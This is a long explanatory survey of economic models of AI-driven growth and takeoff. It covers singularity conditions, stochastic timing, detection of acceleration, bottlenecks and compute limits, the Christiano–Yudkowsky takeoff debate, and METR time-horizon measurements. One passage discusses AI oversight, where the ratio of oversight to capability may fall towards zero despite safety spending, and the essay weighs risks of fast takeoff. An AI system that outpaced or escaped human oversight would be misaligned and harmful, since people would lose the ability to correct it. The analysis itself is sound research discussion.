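Growth can still be very fast. When r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r in every period of length D. With a three-month delay and r = 1.39, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, A would grow from a thousand to a million in 6.4 months, and from a million to a trillion in the next 6.4.

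The proof requires all of the feedback to go through the fixed delay, so it doesn't cover a company that can also make some improvements immediately, for example by changing the instructions it gives its models. Ord notes that a singularity becomes possible again if the delay shrinks quickly enough.

A company could also slow the loop on purpose by assigning some of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues show that diverting a constant share only postpones the singularity. With λ at 1.40, the singularity takes about 2.6 times as long to arrive if the company diverts half the researchers. To prevent it, the company must divert a larger share as A rises. With Chan and colleagues' values, growth becomes only exponential if the company diverts 47% of its AI researchers once A is ten times today's level and 85% once it is a thousand times today's level.

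Even putting nearly all research into oversight, meaning the work of aligning, monitoring and controlling AI systems, may not keep AI under control. In one example that Li and colleagues construct, research eventually shifts this way, and capability grows exponentially without ever reaching infinity. But progress in oversight becomes harder so quickly that the ratio of oversight to capability still falls towards zero. Safety spending can still be useful because it can provide more time, even when it doesn't change the long-run result. Li and colleagues argue that the returns to oversight research should be measured as well as its budget.

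### A distribution instead of a date

Li and colleagues' paper is mainly about chance. In their basic model, which has no deployment delay, improvements arrive one at a time after random waits. The chance that the next one arrives tomorrow rises in proportion to A^ε and doesn't depend on how long the wait has already lasted. Each improvement multiplies A by a fixed factor. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, and its numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

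In this model, chance affects only the date of a singularity. A singularity is certain if r is above 1 and never happens if r is 1 or below. Roodman's random shocks could also make the economy shrink, but here every improvement is a gain.

For their main example, Li and colleagues take ε = 0.39 and an average first doubling time of 4.5 months from Chan and colleagues' projection, and assume that each improvement doubles A. The average time to the singularity is then 19 months, as in the smooth projection, but there is a 5% chance that it comes before 9.7 months and a 5% chance that it comes after 31.9. Much of this range comes from the waits for the first few improvements, which are the longest.

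The range depends strongly on the size of the improvements. The table also shows how many improvements an observer needs to detect the acceleration:

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average months to the singularity | 5–95% range (months) | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average months left at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
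| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

When progress consists of many small improvements, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the date of the singularity is almost as definite as in the smooth equation. When progress depends on a few breakthroughs, the singularity might come within seven months or take almost five years. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, because researchers can't directly measure the size of an improvement in this sense.

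As the singularity approaches in the model, the uncertainty about when it will arrive shrinks in months but not as a share of the time left. This is because the process starts again after each improvement with the same odds, only faster. For improvements that double A, the average remaining time is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5–95% range of 2.1 to 7.1 doubling times. When a doubling is expected to take 4.5 months, the average remaining time is 19 months, give or take about a year. When it is expected to take one month, the average is 4.2 months, with a range of about two to seven.

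This affects how early a response has to start. Suppose a government needs twelve months to put emergency measures in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the singularity. Li and colleagues calculate that it must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. Their example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the government would already be late. Even if it started on the first day, it would have a 14% chance of not finishing in time. A plan tied to the current doubling time would suit this model better than one tied to a calendar date.

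All these ranges assume that r is known, but it is uncertain, which makes very late dates much more likely. One of the estimates behind Chan and colleagues' projection has a 90% interval for r from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues turn this interval into a probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median time to the singularity is 17 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten.

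The chance falls so slowly because the waiting time is inversely proportional to ε. If r is barely above 1, ε is close to zero and the wait can be enormous. At long horizons, doubling the wait only halves the chance that the singularity is still to come. Averaged over the possible values of r above 1, the expected waiting time is infinite, even though the singularity is certain for each value. An average date is therefore of little use when r might be close to 1, and the median and range are more useful.

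### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could notice that improvements are arriving faster and faster. In their test, the observer must decide whether improvements arrive at a constant average rate or each one speeds up the arrival of the next by a known factor. The observer sees every improvement, knows the starting rate, and decides once, after a fixed number of improvements, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

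If each improvement doubles A, the observer needs to see nine of them to detect acceleration, which takes 17.3 months on average. By then, the tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' projection has already happened. An average of 1.7 months remain, about 9% of the original 19, with a 5–95% range of 0.85 to 2.8 months. The test takes this long because the waits between improvements vary greatly by chance. Even when the average rate is constant, one wait is often half as long as the one before it, so a single halving is weak evidence of acceleration.

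Smaller improvements make acceleration visible earlier. When each one adds only 1% to A, the observer needs 130 of them, but these take just 6.6 months and raise A less than fourfold, so about ten months remain. For small improvements, the number needed is approximately

n ≈ 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which each improvement speeds up the next. If ℓ is an eighth as large, the observer needs only four times as many improvements. Evidence accumulates quickly because each further improvement widens the gap between the two hypotheses, and so makes every later wait more informative.

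Real observers see papers, products and benchmark scores, which correspond only loosely to improvements, and they don't know the starting rate or how much each improvement should speed up the next. Not knowing the starting rate might alone raise the required number by about 60%, although Li and colleagues have not proved this. Li and colleagues also don't cover an observer who checks the data after every improvement and raises an alarm as soon as something looks wrong. Checking this often would produce more false alarms.

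But the test leaves out other kinds of evidence. An AI company knows how much of its research is done by AI systems and how quickly those systems finish experiments, so it might recognise a strengthening loop before the timing of improvements could prove it. The result is a good reason not to rely on the growth curve alone for a warning.

### Ripples that shorten towards the singularity

A growth curve might also contain a pattern that forecasters could use to calculate the date of the singularity. Suppose that growth surges and slows in cycles, each half as long as the one before. The surges might come 8 years before the singularity, then 4, 2 and 1. They would be evenly spaced on a graph with the logarithm of the time left along the bottom, so mathematicians call the pattern log-periodic. If the last two gaps between surges were 4 years and 2 years, the later gaps would last 1 year, half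 a year and so on, and the singularity would come 2 years after the latest surge.

The physicist Didier Sornette and his co-author Anders Johansen looked for log-periodic ripples in growth data. These ripples can in theory appear whenever a process with a singularity repeats itself in steps, each a faster copy of the last. Li and colleagues' model with equal-sized improvements has this property because each improvement speeds up everything that follows by the same factor.

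They calculate the size of the ripples by averaging over many possible histories, lined up so that their singularities coincide. For improvements that double A at ε = 0.39, the rate of improvement rises and falls by about 3 parts in a quadrillion, far too little to measure. Because the waits between improvements are random, surges in some histories coincide with lulls in others and cancel almost perfectly. The ripples reach 11% only when each improvement makes the next ones arrive ten times as fast, which at ε = 0.39 would require each improvement to multiply A by about 370.

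Ripples could still be visible in the one history that people live through, since the growth curve of a single history rises in steps that may be easy to see. But the steps come at irregular times, and a forecaster who doesn't yet know the date of the singularity can't line them up with it. If somebody found clear log-periodic ripples in real growth data, they would probably come from something other than a stream of ordinary improvements, perhaps from rare and enormous changes in how the economy grows. Hanson's growth modes, each with a doubling time more than a hundred times shorter than the last, would be large enough. But human history contains only two such transitions, too few to show whether the gaps between them shrink in a regular way.

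## Bottlenecks, thresholds and sudden jumps

AI can speed up most of the work in a laboratory or an economy and still speed up the whole only a little, because the remaining work takes as long as before. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days, but the other 10 days don't change, so the project takes 10.9 days and runs about 9 times faster. If AI speeds up 99 days' worth, the project takes just under 2 days, or about 50 times less. If AI speeds up everything, the project takes one day. Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law:

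speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

where s is the share of the work that AI speeds up and a is the factor by which it does so.

This arithmetic can produce a long slow period followed by a surge. If AI takes over another tenth of the work each year, the project runs twice as fast after five years, 9 times as fast after nine, and 100 times as fast after ten. Automating the last tenth of the work speeds the project up 11-fold, more than automating the first nine tenths did.

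The surge disappears if AI instead takes over half of the remaining work each year. The speed-up is then about 2, 4, 7 and 14 times after successive years. Progress looks like ordinary exponential growth for several years, then flattens as the remaining human work becomes negligible.

The leap in the tenth year also depends on AI going directly from not doing the last tasks to doing them a hundred times faster than people. Businesses usually switch to AI before it is that fast. As Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity at first. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves. If AI initially does the last tenth of the project at human speed, the project still takes 10.9 days. Once AI does that tenth ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 days.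 The total gain is as large as before, but it is spread over the time AI takes to improve at the final tasks.

### How easily one task can make up for another

In the project, every task has to be finished. Elsewhere, people can often do more of one thing and less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, extra work on one task can't make up for any shortage of another, just as extra left shoes don't make up for missing right ones. When σ is above 1, people can do without any single task if they have enough of the others. The general formula is

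gain in output = [(1 − s) + s·a^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where s is now the share of total cost that goes to the tasks AI speeds up. The formula holds fixed the people and machines that work on everything else. At σ = 0.5 it turns into Amdahl's law. For a hundredfold speed-up, it gives these gains:

| Share of tasks AI speeds up | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
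| 90% | 2.7 | 9.2 | 63 | 83 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 50 | 95 | 98 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All four columns end at 100, but the paths to it differ greatly. At σ = 2, speeding up half the tasks brings almost a third of the final gain. At σ = 0.3, speeding up 99% of the tasks multiplies output by only about 7, and speeding up the last 1% multiplies it by another 14.

When σ is below 1, even infinitely fast work on some tasks brings only a limited gain:

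largest possible gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which accounts for about 2% of US output. At σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work with infinite productivity, and they put that work at a third of output. Output rises by a little under a fifth at σ = 0.3, by half at σ = 0.5, and to more than three times its original level at σ = 0.75.

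The value of σ therefore matters more than how capable the AI is. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for tasks, and cite the economist Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour. They also argue that σ should be below 1 for the economy as a whole, because otherwise perfecting a single task would make output infinite. Both 0.3 and 0.75 are consistent with that argument.

In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) projected AI's effects on 65 US industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. In their model, industries with slow productivity growth held back the total only slightly if buyers could switch easily between industries' products, or if workers and capital could move freely.

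### Slow sectors and weak links

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors whose productivity grows slowly come to dominate an economy's costs. Suppose that a shirt and a haircut each take an hour of work, and people want equal numbers of both. If new machines make shirts ten times faster to produce, haircuts take up 91% of the work, and people can have 1.8 times as many of both. If shirts become a hundred times faster to produce than at the start, haircuts take up 99% of the work, but people can have only 1.98 times as many of both as at the start. Almost all further growth has to come from faster haircuts. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it helps explain why farming has shrunk to a tiny share of rich economies while becoming far more productive.

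In 2017 Aghion and colleagues combined the cost disease with automation and simulated three paths. In one, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, about 2% a year in their example, even though machines end up doing nearly all the tasks. Workers still receive about two thirds of all income, because they do the work that has become scarce. In another, technology also improves in other ways, and machines take over tasks just fast enough to keep capital's share of income constant. Growth accelerates for 150 years, until the simulation stops automation.

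The third path alternates between thirty years of automation, when growth is high, and thirty years without any, when growth is low. Aghion and colleagues think this at least superficially resembles recent US history, in which slow growth has coincided with a high share of income for capital. Someone living through a slow period might conclude that automation had ended for good.

Research can have the same kind of bottleneck. If machines take over a fixed share of research tasks and σ is below 1, human researchers remain the scarce input, so technology gets a one-time boost but doesn't grow faster in the long run. If machines keep taking over more of the remaining tasks, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which permanently raises the growth rate. But a singularity requires machines to do every task.

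At σ = 1, a singularity can happen earlier. Suppose machines do a share x of the tasks in both production and research. Output becomes infinite in finite time if

x / ((1 − x)(1 − φ)) > 1

where φ again measures how much existing technology helps the next discovery. At φ = ½, a value Aghion and colleagues use as an illustration, a third of the tasks is enough. At φ = −2, the value that Jones and Tonetti take from Bloom and colleagues, machines must do three quarters.

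### Growth that explodes slowly

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Michael Kremer, whose population model appears above, helped introduce the idea in another 1993 paper. The paper was inspired partly by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one cheap part, a rubber seal called an O-ring, had become brittle in the cold.

To find out how automation contributed to past growth, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate the share done by machines at various dates. For private business as a whole, the estimated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Over that period, machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity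 growth, because weak links would have limited the gains from better machines at the tasks already automated.

Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement". If machines took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate a future in which automation produces more ideas and those ideas produce more automation. In one version, machines everywhere keep improving at the pace of the whole private economy, and in the other, they improve as fast as machines have in the computer industry. Each version has three endings, because the historical data can't show what happens to the last few tasks.

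| | Pace of the private economy | Pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people (points a year) | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Growth in income per person at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Ending if people must always do 3% of tasks | Growth falls towards 0.5% | Growth falls towards 0.5% |
| Ending if people's share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth slowly approaches 19% | Infinite income before 2060 |
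| Ending if machines eventually do everything | Growth explodes in the distant future | Infinite income before 2060 |

In the first version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant, and the three endings look the same for the next 75 years, so there would be almost no early economic evidence of which one was coming. In his May talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) summed up later results from the same model by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly". In those results, the faster version reaches 13% growth by 2040.

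The slow version is less robust than the 13% suggests. In the middle ending, long-run growth depends on Φ, the strength of the feedback loop, which corresponds to 1 + ε in the basic growth law. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, but if Φ is below 1 and population grows 1% a year, growth settles at Φ / (1 − Φ) per cent. Jones and Tonetti obtain a Φ of 0.95 for the private economy, which gives the 19%. Long-run growth would be 9% if Φ were 0.90 and 49% if it were 0.98, and their data aren't precise enough to distinguish between these values.

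The dates in the fast version also need correcting, because income per person did not grow by 4.2% a year in the early 2020s. The year 2060 is better understood as roughly forty years after machines everywhere begin to improve the way computers have.

Weak links also limit AI's benefits more than its risks. In the working paper behind the talk, Jones notes that machines must take over nearly all the weak links to accelerate growth, whereas a criminal needs to break only one. An AI system that excels only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system even if it added little to output.

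### Whether AI will reach the remaining tasks in time

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) accepts that AI will improve very rapidly but, following Jones, expects land, natural resources, and slow organisational and political change to limit its effect on growth.

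Optimists can accept the weak-links formula and still expect an explosion soon, because they expect AI to take over the remaining tasks faster than machines have in the past. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. This is mainly because it expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, whereas Jones and Tonetti's historical pace implies the 2040s or later. The argument is that earlier machines each did one job, while today's AI systems apply what they learn on one task to others, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 would barely show the change. Once human labour is no longer the weak link, σ between human and automated tasks stops mattering, and something else, such as energy, limits growth.

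This is a reasonable objection to extrapolating from the last seventy years, since an AI system that learns any task would not leave a long tail of difficult ones. The evidence for robots by 2030 is much weaker. It is largely the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, plus a few demonstrations of dexterity. Bayesian Investor claims that the pattern extends to physical work, but a trend measured on computer tasks can't establish that.

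Some of the weak links may also not matter for growth. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people could still be doing for decades include caring for a confused patient with dementia at night and running a kindergarten classroom. In their model every task is essential, so these tasks hold back everything else. But robot factories can build more robot factories without kindergartens. If the tasks that are hard to automate mostly serve consumers, machine production could accelerate while much of what people buy remained scarce.

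In Tadepalli's model of AI research, the share of tasks that only humans can do falls as AI software improves. A 1% improvement in the software (A) shrinks that share by μ percent. If μ is 1, each doubling of A halves the human share, as in the second timetable for the 100-day project. If μ is close to zero, the share hardly changes, and the human tasks remain a bottleneck however efficient the AI becomes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow the rest.

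### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do all the thinking in AI research would still have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs besides human labour that could hold them back: compute for experiments, compute to run the AI researchers, compute to train new models, and data. Data could run short in some fields but not others. According to Chan and colleagues, internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. In biology, the answers may have to come from slow and expensive laboratory work.

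Most of the argument is about compute for experiments. One view is that better researchers waste fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ideas, design tests more carefully and learn more from small tests. This implies a high σ between research labour and compute. The other view, which implies a low σ, is that every important idea eventually needs a compute-intensive test at full scale, whoever proposed it.

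Whitfill and Wu show that when the stock of chips is fixed, the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as usual. If σ is below 1, adding AI researchers eventually stops helping, and an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. If ideas did become easier to find, even a fixed team of humans could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

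They estimated σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. They found a σ of 2.58, which means that when pay rises by 10% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by about 26%. On this estimate, a shortage of compute would not prevent an explosion.

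The second specification counts experiments instead of raw compute. As the best models grow, experiments at nearly full scale need more compute, so cheaper chips don't necessarily make them cheaper. The price of these experiments rose faster than pay, yet companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with staff. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. On this estimate, adding AI researchers without more compute would achieve almost nothing.

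Both results are uncertain. The data contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, which is especially a problem for the second specification, and they warn that its estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 rather than above it, though not clearly distinguishable from 1.

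A σ below 1 also wouldn't rule out a large temporary speed-up. If labour receives a third of research spending, the formula for the largest possible gain implies that unlimited AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would raise research effort by at most half at σ = 0.5, but to as much as 38 times its original level at σ = 0.9. So it matters how far below 1 σ is, as well as whether it is below 1.

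Researchers could answer much of this by experiment. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ. Ho and Whitfill proposed a trial with randomly chosen compute budgets. Such a trial could also vary the amount of AI labour and measure how much extra labour makes up for a halved budget.

A second kind of experiment would test how well small trials predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale gives the right answer, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale test. A fixed advantage like this doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion. But if AI systems get better at extrapolating as they improve, the same chips yield more and more useful experiments, and compute limits progress less. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, while other small-scale results may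 be of little use for predicting how the largest models behave.

### Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff

The debate about bottlenecks overlaps with an older one about whether takeoff will be sudden or gradual. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. AI Impacts, a group that collects historical evidence for forecasts about AI, points out that such definitions leave unclear when a takeoff has begun or finished.

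The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a criterion for slow takeoff based only on world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling.

"Slow" is a misleading word for this, because a four-year doubling means average growth of 19% a year, faster than China at its peak and about five times the recent world average. The criterion limits how abruptly growth may speed up. If growth is hyperbolic, the four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling begins as long as each doubling takes more than a quarter as long as the last. This holds when the feedback exponent is below 2. Roodman's fit to world output has an exponent of 0.55, so it easily meets the criterion. An economy that switched abruptly from a doubling time of years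 to one of weeks, as in some versions of Hanson's next growth mode, would not.

History mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long, and identified a likely exception between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, roughly when farming spread. But the output figures for those millennia are too rough to show how abrupt the change was.

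### Weaker versions and thresholds

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* for a slow takeoff, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can do) before anyone builds the real thing. That version would still transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the real thing would. The most powerful systems will then enter an economy that weaker ones have already changed.

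Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes that "slightly worse" implies "almost as useful". He and Christiano debated the question online in September 2021. According to *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, Yudkowsky expects a "phase change", while Christiano expects investment and capability to rise continuously, and the economy to be growing at a wild rate already before general intelligence arrives.

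One of Yudkowsky's main examples is human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' and built on much the same plan, but only humans have travelled to the Moon. A modest change in the brain made an enormous difference to what the species could do. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, whereas AI companies select for usefulness at every stage, so they are unlikely to miss such a large gain until the last moment.

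Christiano's reply weakens the analogy, but thresholds can also arise when everyone is trying to make the system useful. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the job less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90%. A small, smooth improvement in reliability per step can therefore take the system from useless to dependable. Companies can soften such thresholds by having people check the work or by splitting it into shorter jobs, and in many jobs an early mistake doesn't ruin the result.

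Yudkowsky has also compared AI with a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.99 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.01 it grows about 20,000-fold in a thousand generations. AI research has a similar threshold at r = 1, but just above it, growth speeds up very slowly. With r at 1.05, the tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' projection takes almost ten years instead of a year and a half. The comparison supports a sudden takeoff only if r rises well past 1 in a short time, or if rounds of research are extremely quick, as neutron generations are.

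The 100-day project suggests another threshold, when people leave the work altogether. Christiano doubts this would be dramatic. If human work were holding back a process that could otherwise run a hundred times faster, companies would already have strong reasons to redesign the process around it or hand the work to a less competent AI, so people would be helping only modestly by the time they left. His argument agrees with Jones and Tonetti's point about switching costs, but it assumes that a less competent AI can do the last tasks at all.

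Neither man claimed certainty. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. Faster AI progress since then has made his criterion for a slow takeoff harder to meet, because it requires businesses to use weaker systems widely enough, and for long enough, to double world output. If much stronger systems follow within a year or two, businesses may not have time to do that, even if AI capability never jumps.

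### Jumps and steep curves

In a true jump, capability or output rises to a much higher level without any intermediate system ever existing. Nuclear weapons come close to this. The Hiroshima bomb released over 3,000 times as much energy as its own weight in TNT, and nobody had built an explosive with anywhere near half that energy for its weight. On a steep curve, intermediate systems do exist, but better ones replace them too quickly for anyone to make much use of them.

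A smooth curve can fail Christiano's criterion. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part starts so small that it can grow very quickly for years without much effect on the total. In a reply, a reader considers the case where AI and human labour are perfect substitutes, so total output is the sum of the two. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year as AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1% to 100% of human output, which, with a little ordinary growth, also doubled the total, so the economy just passes the test.

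If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI is only an eighth the size of the human economy. The takeoff then counts as fast, because total output has grown by only about a quarter over the previous four years. Yet AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, the value of US AI production grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, slightly below the dividing line. At constant prices, it grew about 27-fold a year, well above the line. Which figure is more relevant depends on whether prices keep collapsing once AI competes directly with workers.

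The distinction matters for anyone trying to prepare, because only a steep curve produces a weaker system first, and people with access to that system can study how it behaves and what it can do. But if companies use their best systems internally first, outsiders may see only the products released every few months, and a steep curve will look like a jump. Training models in separate generations has a similar effect. More frequent measurements from inside the companies would distinguish the two cases, though on a steep enough curve the results would arrive too late to change what happened next.

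## Whether AI progress is measurably speeding up

A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year, but its growth is accelerating only if later doublings take less than four months. A one-time drop in doubling time can also be mistaken for continuing acceleration. For example, one quantity might take 8 months for each of its first two doublings and 4 months for every doubling after that. In another, each doubling might take 76% as long as the last, as in Chan and colleagues' projection, so that if the first takes 8 months, the fourth takes 3.5. Comparing only the first and fourth doublings would show a similar speed-up in both. But the first quantity would keep doubling every 4 months, while the second would reach infinity less than three years from the start.

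### The length of tasks AI can complete

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. METR then fits a curve to each model's success rate and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, as Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*. A horizon of 12 hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes people 12 hours, not that the model itself works for 12 hours.

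*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The average doubling time between successive models on this list fell from 6.3 months to 3.7 and then to 3.0, which looks like acceleration.

METR's own fits use many more models and seem to agree. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which METR published in January, found shorter doubling times when the data started later. Two later sources provide a check on this trend. In April, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its forecasters' estimates of the current doubling time in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR updated its figures in November, and Faisal (2026) reports the new doubling time in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human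 Work*, citing the news site The Information.

| Reading | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026, data since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026, data since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| METR, January 2026, data since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | 4 to 4.5 months (122 to 137 days) | 6- to 8-fold |
| METR, November 2026, from Faisal | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10-fold |

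The first three rows are weaker evidence of acceleration than they appear, because the periods overlap. The data since 2019 include all the data since 2024. A single change in early 2024, from doubling every seven months to doubling every three, would put the three fits in the same order, because the longer periods mix slow years with fast ones. If doubling times had kept shrinking, the two later readings should be below 89 days, but both are above it. METR's horizon is doubling quickly, but there is no clear sign that the doubling time is still shrinking.

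The faster pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. Companies could multiply that spending many times over while it was small, but once it is a large part of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The November reading of 3.6 months doesn't show a slowdown yet.

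### Why the newest models are hard to measure

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The low end would mean that the horizon had doubled about every eight months since GPT-5, which would be a slowdown, while the high end would mean a doubling about every six weeks. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artifact. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* likewise describes the horizon as doubling roughly every 3.5 months in 2025 and then making a big jump that was not reliably measured. By May, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

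METR responded with longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the November update as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Faisal, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon grew from 12 hours to 40 in the seven months after Opus 4.6, doubling about every four months. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

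METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon based on checkable tasks mostly tracks the abilities that companies can train most easily. AI research also involves choosing which questions to pursue, and the horizon could double many times without models getting much better at that.

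### Scales that bend the curve

Ord warns that the same progress can look linear, exponential or infinite depending on the scale, using the time horizon as an example. A horizon that doubles every four months grows exponentially in hours, but its logarithm rises in a straight line. An AI system that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon without being infinitely intelligent.

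Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work. Its horizon is ln 2 divided by that rate. At 0.10 mistakes an hour, the horizon is about 7 hours. If developers lower the rate by 0.01 every month, the horizon reaches 14 hours after five months, 35 hours after eight and 69 hours after nine. After ten months it is infinite. The doubling times shrink as they would before a singularity, even though the error rate falls by the same amount each month. If developers instead halve the error rate every four months, the horizon doubles every four months and never becomes infinite.

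Shrinking doubling times in METR's series would therefore not prove that research was speeding itself up. Evidence of the same acceleration on a different scale, ideally one that measures the speed of research, would help.

### Epoch's index since 2024

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, exponential progress appears as a steady gain in points. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the task length in METR's horizon at 80% success, a stricter version of the usual measure.

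In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, some 90% faster than before. By Naam's rule, that is one doubling every four months, compared with one about every seven and a half months earlier. Both figures are close to METR's. The rule is based on models that METR tested, so the match isn't independent confirmation, but it suggests that the two series show the same acceleration.

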